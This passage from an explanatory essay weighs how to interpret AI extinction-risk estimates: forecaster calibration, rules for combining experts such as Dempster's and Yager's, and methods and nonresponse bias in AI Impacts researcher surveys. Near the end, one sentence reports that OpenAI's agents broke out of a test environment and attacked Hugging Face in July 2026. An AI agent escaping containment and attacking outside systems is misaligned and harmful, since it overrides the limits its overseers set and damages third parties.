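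They support the second point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common one. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

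These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures a tiny difference in skill, and because only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to separate them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,100 if all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. If 300 independent events each had the 1% probability a forecaster gave them, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

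People can therefore test skill at predicting rare events, but nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble AI extinction. A good general forecasting record can't substitute for such a test. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows mathematically that forecasts can be well calibrated by the usual definitions and still be unreliable about extreme outcomes. That result is about quantities that forecasters can observe many times, and reliability is even harder to judge for a one-off event.

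Hickman thinks short-term questions can show who understands AI better. If the pace of progress keeps surprising someone, she would trust them less when they dismiss AI as hype. That is reasonable for claims about progress, but the evidence so far doesn't support extending it to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate, so their records don't help an outsider decide who is right about those risks.

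### Which way the errors go

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They point to selection into the field and to circles in which a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They add that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives an infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens, but hardly any penalty for giving 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. An unsure forecaster therefore scores best by choosing a figure towards the top of her range.

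Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% will get the best expected score for her forecast by answering about 0.5%, the average of the two. That is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one, but it is also the figure she should use when deciding how much to pay for insurance, so the scoring doesn't reward her for exaggerating.

They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers. But they also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander asked in a comment how they could be so confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepted the essay's recommendation that governments prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, but he wanted governments to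 check that those policies would also do good if the risk were high. His objection seems right, because unreliable forecasts are a reason for uncertainty, and responding to them by treating the risk as small is also a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be better to use words instead of numbers, partly because people understand the same number so differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But Hickman points out that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, and are vaguer than numbers.

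Numbers also let readers check whether a person's estimates are consistent, as one of her own examples shows by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of coming to believe in a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. Readers couldn't have found this inconsistency if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "quite unlikely".

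An unreliable estimate can still justify a cheap precaution, as it did for the car buyer, but a very costly policy needs a more reliable one. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000, and a hundredfold error like that could easily change whether the policy is worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in principle answer it. They want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods along with their numbers.

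### The event, the date and the conditions

Before doing arithmetic, the official should find out what her experts were estimating, since p(doom) has no fixed meaning and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method of calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a catastrophe from the permanent loss of humanity's future. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, and it might also lose control of its future gradually, as institutions change, without a catastrophe. An expert could put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, think that humanity would recover from nine in ten catastrophes, and add 4% for a gradual loss of control. That expert's p(doom) would be 20% if the term meant catastrophe and 6% if it meant the permanent loss of humanity's future.

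Dates can matter just as much. If the first expert means 15% within ten years and the second means 20% by 2100, the first is far more worried. If the risk per year is constant, 15% in ten years becomes about 70% by 2100, while 20% by 2100 is about 3% in the next ten years. Few people think the risk is constant, but the calculation shows how misleading it is to compare the percentages without their dates.

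The conditions a stated probability assumes are harder to specify. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies build the systems and try to keep them controllable as part of making a good product. An expert might think the risk is 20% if governments do nothing more and 5% if they act. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she could truthfully say 20%, 5% or 12.5%.

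*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which organisers asked a Harvard audience a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, but added a condition, the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and more than two years had passed since the earlier survey, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the added word.

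### One person, two probabilities

Even when the event, date and conditions are fixed, an expert can have two different probabilities, an inside view and an all-things-considered view. The expert reaches the second by adjusting the first for what other informed people think.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, helpfully gives both. He put probabilities on a series of claims that would undercut the case for doom, such as that superhuman AI won't try to take over, and combined them into an inside view of 42.22%. He then noted that the median superforecaster saw only a 0.88% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Because he trusts superforecasters' ability to predict the future more than his own, he gave their figure a weight of 60%:

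0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The 80% he had used a year earlier would have given about 9%. Keeping the 60% but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, would have given about 5%. The two decimal places come from the multiplication and don't reflect how much he knows.

His headline figure had been 3.38% the year before. It rose mostly because he decided that he had previously adjusted his inside view too heavily. The inside view itself had risen only from 37.5% to 42.22%. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might think the evidence had become five times as alarming.

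The official's two experts could, in the same way, disagree much more than their answers show. Suppose one has an inside view of 5% and the other 30%, and they talk before she calls. If each moves 40% of the way towards the other, they will tell her 15% and 20%. She will think they nearly agree, although one's inside view is six times the other's. If she plans to combine experts' answers, she should ask for their inside views, since otherwise she may count the same opinions twice. If she can consult only one expert, the all-things-considered view is more useful.

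### How much evidence lies behind a number

The economist John Maynard Keynes described another thing that a probability leaves out in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book *A Treatise on Probability*. The probability of a claim depends on the balance between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence. What he called weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is altogether. A new piece of evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it where it was, but it always adds weight. (This is different from the evidential weight of an expert's opinion.)

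Two coins can both have a 50% probability of landing heads on the next toss, even though one has never been tossed and the other has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. If every degree of bias, toward heads or tails, seemed equally likely for each coin before any tosses, three heads in a row would raise that probability to 80% for the first coin but only to 50.1% for the second.

Someone who has to bet on the next toss can ignore the difference in weight, but someone who can wait shouldn't, because a few more tosses of the untested coin would teach her a lot. Perhaps this is why Keynes wrote that, after much thought, he remained unsure how important weight was. An official deciding about AI is usually more like the person who can wait. If her experts' figures rest on little evidence, she has more reason to pay for research and to choose policies she can reverse.

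Philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure the weight of evidence behind a probability. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) defends using a range of probabilities instead of a single one and treating a narrower range as a sign of more evidence. An expert who says "between 14% and 16%" claims to know much more than one who says "between 1% and 60%", though both might answer 15% if asked for a single number.

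### Lohn's three numbers

Lohn wants experts to report their ignorance separately from their probabilities. In his example, a six-sided die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides nobody has seen. One of the three sides people have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a sensible probability of rolling one. But depending on the unseen sides, the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

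Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calls the first number Belief. Plausibility is 1 minus the certainty that the event won't happen, here 4/6. These terms come from evidence theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the certainty that the event will happen by the sum of the two certainties.

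Two experts who both say 25% could therefore mean very different things. One might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She claims to know everything relevant, and she has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. Her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. The other might hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence, but it is also three to one against, so his probability is 0.001/0.004, or 25%. His Belief is 0.001 and his Plausibility is 0.997. The first expert would expect to learn little from further research, while the second might change his mind completely.

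Ignorance could also account for some disagreements. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The concerned would have assigned 0.0015 to Belief against it and 0.998 to ignorance, while the sceptics would have assigned 0.4995 and 0.5. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against a catastrophe is. Lohn doesn't claim they thought this, because nobody asked them. He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

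The conversion to a probability is fragile. If a tiny bit of new evidence changed the ignorant expert's numbers to [0.003, 0.001, 0.996], his probability would jump from 25% to 75%. Dividing his ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50% both before and after the new evidence, which seems a fairer description of a person who knows almost nothing. Under the original conversion, an expert with some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, such as [0.25, 0, 0.75], would get a probability of 100%.

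Lohn also acknowledges that experts who give three numbers are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice with this method than with probabilities. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to show which method is more accurate, and his main aim is clearer communication. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has often argued against Belief and Plausibility. Lohn reports Pearl's criticism that they can't always be read as the lowest and highest values the probability could have, especially after an analyst has combined conflicting opinions. Pearl did think they offer a rich language for describing evidence.

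### Combining 15% and 20%

The official still has to do something with her two answers. Lohn uses the same pair of numbers to compare two rules for combining experts who have independent evidence. Suppose first that neither expert admits to any ignorance, so that their numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Both rules begin by multiplying:

- both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
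- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the probability of a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03 to catastrophe, 0.68 to no catastrophe and 0.29 to ignorance. The belief in a catastrophe is then 0.03, and its plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

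Now suppose the experts have no evidence against a catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, so their numbers are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. Their evidence doesn't conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The experts' answers are still 15% and 20%, but the Belief is about ten times as high as before, only because the analyst made a different guess about what they meant by the other 85% and 80%.

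Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree sharply. Suppose one expert is 99% sure a catastrophe would begin with a pathogen, another is 99% sure it would begin with an AI escaping control, and each gives the remaining 1% to a cyberattack. A cyberattack is the only cause both consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules sometimes lead to paradoxes and that none is always best.

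It may seem strange that two experts who say 15% and 20% could together justify 4.2%. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. It does, but only for someone who would have put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% before hearing from either expert. Weatherson derives a more general formula for two experts with independent evidence, where the listener would have adopted either expert's probability if she had heard it alone. In odds, it comes to this:

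combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) / starting odds

If the official started at 10%, her odds were 1 to 9, or 0.11. The experts' odds are 0.18 and 0.25, so the combined odds are about 0.40, which is a probability of 28%. Each expert had evidence that would have raised her estimate, and because the evidence is independent, both together raise it more than either would alone. If she started at 50%, each expert's evidence would have lowered her estimate a lot, and together they lower it to 4.2%. If she started at 1%, the same two answers would raise it to 81%.

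All of this assumes that the experts have different evidence. Weatherson uses his jar of ten marbles to show what happens when their evidence overlaps. After Ivy looks into the jar, Carmen replaces some of the unmarked marbles and shows it to a second expert. Suppose both experts report a 70% chance that the marked marble is white. If Carmen replaced all nine unmarked marbles, the listener should raise his probability to 84%. If she replaced none, both experts saw the same marbles, and he should stay at 70%.

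When experts share only some of their evidence, he suggests mixing the two answers in proportion to how much of the evidence is independent. When they share all of it, he uses a geometric average, which for 15% and 20% is 17.4%. If half the evidence were independent and the official started at 10%, a similar mixture would give her about 23%. He finds that this shortcut closely matches the exact figures for the marbles, but warns that real experts are much more complicated.

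| Method | What it assumes about the two experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Equal weight, mostly shared evidence | 17.5% |
| Geometric average | The same | 17.4% |
| Dempster's rule | Independent evidence, no ignorance | 4.2% |
| Yager's rule | Independent evidence, with conflict treated as ignorance | Belief 0.03, Plausibility 0.32 |
| Either rule | Independent evidence, no evidence against a catastrophe | Belief 0.32, Plausibility 1 |
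| Independent updates | Both started from 10% | 28% |

The arithmetic is correct in every method. The methods give different results because the official doesn't know what the experts based their numbers on, and each method makes a different assumption about it.

Averaging the forecasts is probably the safest choice for a reader who can't find out more. On the questions in the 2022 tournament that have been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But those questions only asked about the next few years.

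A short conversation with the experts would help her more than a cleverer formula. If both formed their views by reading the paper by Chan and colleagues, she should stay at about 17%. If one has tested unreleased models, the other has studied how governments respond to emergencies, and both would have said 10% before doing that work, she should go up to about 28%.

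## What surveys of AI researchers measure

An official with two experts on the phone can ask what each means by 15% or 20%, but with 1,500 experts she has to rely on whoever chose the respondents and wrote the questions. For AI researchers, that has mostly been AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016.

### The 2024 survey

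Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, or 2,052 people, and 1,580 remained once the organisers had removed those they had invited by mistake. (The website of AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

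In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer in 2024 was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Some respondents saw slightly different versions of the question. Across all versions, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

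At the other end, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. But about three quarters gave at least 1%, which is far from negligible for an outcome this bad. Hanania therefore goes too far in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by concluding from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. Still, the answers don't much help someone who needs to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 25%.

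People often change the question when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The number is right, but the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. The organisers say in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that they don't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, though they see some evidence that it was a small part. Scher also added the condition "if we keep building it". A researcher who expects governments to stop AI development in time could, without contradiction, answer 2% to the survey's question and 30% to Scher's.

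### Four rounds

AI Impacts has kept most of its survey questions almost identical since 2016, so the rounds form a series. The organisers invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023 and 2024.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Median for extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
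| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The dates come from combining all respondents' forecasts, except the 2016 survey's date for occupations, which is based on the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). All the forecasts are conditional on science continuing without major disruption, such as a war.

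The doubling in the last column doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried in a year. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%. If the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, the median will probably jump from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 2024 figure of 51% is at the top of that range.

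The mean rose much less than the median, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Some of the change may be due to differences in who answered, since each round invites a new set of authors and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The surveys are better evidence that concern has lasted than that it has doubled.

### Tasks and occupations

In the survey, high-level machine intelligence exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate question asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. In 2024, the forecast date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

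The gap was even larger in earlier rounds, at 105 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. According to Portfolio, the researchers who reported the 2024 results don't know why it is so large, though different definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes respondents think about how fast AI is improving, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges. A politician who hears only about 2042 will think there is much less time to prepare than one who hears only about 2098.

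AI Impacts also asks about dates in two ways. It gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. It gives others a year and asks how likely the event is by then. A respondent with a settled view should give matching answers either way. If she thinks there is a 50% chance by 2045, she should answer the first question with the number of years until 2045, and the second with 50% when the year given is 2045.

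The organisers randomly assign each person one form of the question, so a large difference between the groups would come from the form rather than the people. AI Impacts found in its early rounds that the form affected people's forecasts, and it has asked the questions both ways ever since. Its headline dates combine the two sets of answers, so neither form alone determines the result, but anyone who reads only the headline won't see the difference.

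### Different questions about extinction

Each respondent also gets one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version has no time limit, the second is about the next 100 years, and the third is about people failing to control future AI systems. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third.

The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, but 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. These can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people saw the two versions of the question, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made a catastrophe easier to imagine. But because people answered in round numbers, a modest shift in the answers could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

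The 100-year limit did not change the median. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have hardly noticed the limit.

AI Impacts claims that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, however the question is worded. The data support this for AI Impacts' own wordings, but not for every reasonable one. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a similar question, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges.

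Every respondent divides 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2016 medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. Each respondent's answers could add up to 100% even so, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. The 5% for "extremely bad" is therefore a typical answer to one part of the question, and the five medians together don't describe any respondent's view.

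### The middle answer and the average answer

The difference between medians and means also matters for the extinction question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

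Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64% would produce the same two figures, a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If the most worried person answered 94% instead, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. The median therefore describes a typical respondent better. The mean would suit someone who thought each respondent was equally likely to have the right probability, but it depends heavily on a worried minority. A headline that gives only one of the figures can make the same answers look mild or alarming.

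Readers can also easily confuse the probability that researchers give with the share of researchers who hold a view. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That figure is a share of researchers, whereas the 10% from AI Impacts is a probability, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well expect the long-term effect to be good.

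The same person may also give a different answer a week later. Suppose that 30% of researchers would, on reflection, put the risk at 10% or more, but that a fifth of them, and a fifth of everyone else, answer hastily and give a figure on the wrong side of 10%. A survey would then find that 38% put the risk at 10% or more (24% who would say so on reflection and 14% who would not). Organisers can detect this kind of error by asking the same people the same question twice. A larger sample doesn't remove it, because hasty answers are just as common among 10,000 people as among 100.

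### The people who didn't reply

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the 2023 results because only 15% of those invited had responded. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who responded.

The objection that people who didn't reply may hold different views is serious. In 2024, about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and about half of those put the risk at 10% or more. The share of all invited researchers who would put it that high could be anywhere from about 5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a figure below 10%, to about 95%, if every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more.

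Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate response bias could change the result a lot. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share would be 34% instead of 51%. For their true share to be 10%, they would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply.

The organisers take several precautions against such a bias, including writing to every author they can find at the chosen venues, which is much better than asking people they know. For comparison, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mainly people with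 something to say.

AI Impacts sends reminders, pays people to take part, and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped that question had been unworried.

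This deals well with the worry that people left in annoyance when they saw the questions, but not with the much larger number who never opened the survey. The organisers looked up details of many people who hadn't replied in 2023. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower participation would have made the results slightly too low.

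The organisers can look up the university of a researcher who never replied, but not that researcher's opinions. In 2024 they gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined, and only 12 people used it. Two of them worried about the effects of such surveys. One saw this kind of research as advocacy for slowing AI progress, or close to it, and the other thought attention to long-term risks might come at the expense of present problems. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common these reasons are.

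Another check was for bias from researchers with a special interest in AI safety, who probably reply more often. The organisers asked how much thought people had given to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the result, at least in 2023. A milder bias could remain, because people who like speculating about the future of AI may be more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it.

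The organisers also think that the sample underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Many of the people who know the newest systems best work there. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. This could make the forecast dates too early without making the researchers any more worried.

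### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

If people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, their answers didn't skew the survey's result. But this also means that more thought doesn't seem to have changed the answer much. The 5% might then be less a conclusion from evidence than the number that comes to mind when people are asked about a disaster that seems unlikely but possible.

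AI Impacts points out that people who had thought a lot about AI risk gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of it, so more thought didn't make the concern disappear. But this doesn't show that thinking about AI risk makes people worried, because worried people are also more likely to spend time on the subject. The same problem made Field's results hard to interpret.

Some experts don't think they can put a number on AI risk. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction or a similar loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it. In AI Impacts' surveys, at least 90% of the people who see an ordinary question answer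 it, so some of the estimates may come from researchers who would have preferred to say that nobody knows.

The organisers accept that the forecasts aren't very reliable and recommend treating them as rough estimates. They still think the forecasts are worth collecting because governments must decide whether to regulate AI or speed up its development, and every such decision depends on somebody's guess about the future. They would rather have guesses from many fairly well-informed people than unstated guesses from whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify acting on the difference between 5% and 10%.

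### Small numbers and funders

Another criticism is that someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5% when a figure like 0.0001% would be closer to their view. This worry is reasonable, because members of the public gave answers hundreds of thousands of times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples.

AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that many others gave 10% or more, which would be strange if 5% meant almost nothing, and that it knows of only one study that found the effect. The first point is persuasive against simple rounding, but less persuasive against the possibility that people had no definite probability in mind until the question suggested a scale. Examples of very rare events could then have pulled their answers down.

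Critics have also suspected that the survey serves its funders. The organisers reply that they have little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Readers have to take the organisers' word about their motives, but they can check that the wording of the questions has barely changed since 2016. A wish to please today's funders therefore couldn't easily have shaped the questions, though it could affect which results the organisers emphasise.

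### What the surveys ask about reasons

AI Impacts collects some information about why researchers answer as they do. In 2016, it showed them an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked whether the argument pointed to an important problem. It also asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues later modelled, was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 29% thought the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

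Survey questions about specific arguments for AI risk are a useful addition to probability estimates because they show which steps researchers reject. Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion may still fear a slower loss of control, and these questions could distinguish that person from someone who sees no danger. But the percentage of researchers who find an argument unconvincing doesn't show what they think is wrong with it.

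A random subset of respondents also gets open questions and can write an explanation. AI Impacts mentions these comments mainly to say that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Press accounts of the survey usually report only the numbers, so most readers see more than a thousand opinions without explanations. The comments would be more useful if the organisers sorted them by argument and reported how many people relied on each, along with the probabilities those people gave.

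The survey does include questions about which harms worry people. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results are compatible, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening.

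That larger survey is very probably the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of completed questionnaires. Low response rates weaken both the 3% figure and AI Impacts' own figures.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same group of people in roughly monthly waves since the summer of 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had reached its eighth wave and could ask panellists again about AI's effect on society. When the same people change their answers, the change can't come from a different mix of respondents, as it always could in the AI Impacts series.

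The institute also collects panellists' rationales, which are especially useful where forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The rationales could show whether the two groups disagree about AI's mathematical ability or about how much help counts as substantial.

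The panel's first report contained a serious error in how it presented one result. The institute had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

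The institute presented these figures as probabilities, saying in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, a forum essay, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that this claim did not match the question in the back of the report. Another forum writer, titotal, agreed and pressed the point. The institute then corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

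A panellist who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance that most of the panel will. Another who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will, also predicts 23% on average. A third might predict about the same average by seeing a 45% chance that 51% will choose it and a 55% chance that nobody will. The chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario could therefore be anything from zero to nearly 46%, and readers can't tell which from the published average.

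The average is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario as the best match of the three. Many may choose it even if AI has transformed software and research by then but cured no cancers. The chance that everything in the description comes true is presumably much lower.

It makes sense to ask the question this way because nobody can define in advance exactly how good the novels must be or how many cures are enough, and a vote in 2030 at least gives a definite result against which to score the forecasts. But panellists then have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the progress of AI. A panellist who expects rapid progress but thinks the others will be slow to recognise it should predict a low percentage. To learn what panellists themselves expect, the institute would also have to ask how likely they think each scenario is.

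The forum writers found the mistake because the institute had published the exact question. If it had published only the summary, readers could not have known that 23% wasn't the chance of rapid progress.

### From researchers' opinions to the risk

AI Impacts thinks its survey is valuable mainly because it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024, about 760 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and all of them had published at leading venues. Their answers refute the claim even if none of the researchers who didn't reply were worried.

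The survey is less reliable on how common the view is, and it can't establish how large the risk is. A random sample of 1,489 researchers would normally give the share who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more to within about 2.5 percentage points. Surveying every AI researcher in the world would remove that margin of error, but we would know the probability of a catastrophe no better unless researchers' beliefs tend to follow the truth. People who had thought about the question and people who hadn't gave similar answers, which is a reason to doubt that their beliefs follow the truth closely.

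The results also date from December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, as SMARTmania recounts. Respondents may have changed their minds since then, so anyone who quotes the 10% should give the survey date rather than the publication date.

Researchers' answers are much stronger evidence of what they want, because no outside fact has to confirm a preference. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. An official could therefore tell the public that most of the researchers who replied wanted more safety research, but not that most wanted AI development to slow down.

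## How courts and medicine treat opinion without grounds

An official who reads a survey of AI researchers can't ask the respondents how they reached their answers. Judges and the committees that write medical guidelines can question their experts, and both have long dealt with experts whose reasons were poor or missing. A federal judge in the United States can stop a jury from hearing such an expert. Medical committees have usually ranked expert opinion below every kind of research.

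### From general acceptance to reliable methods

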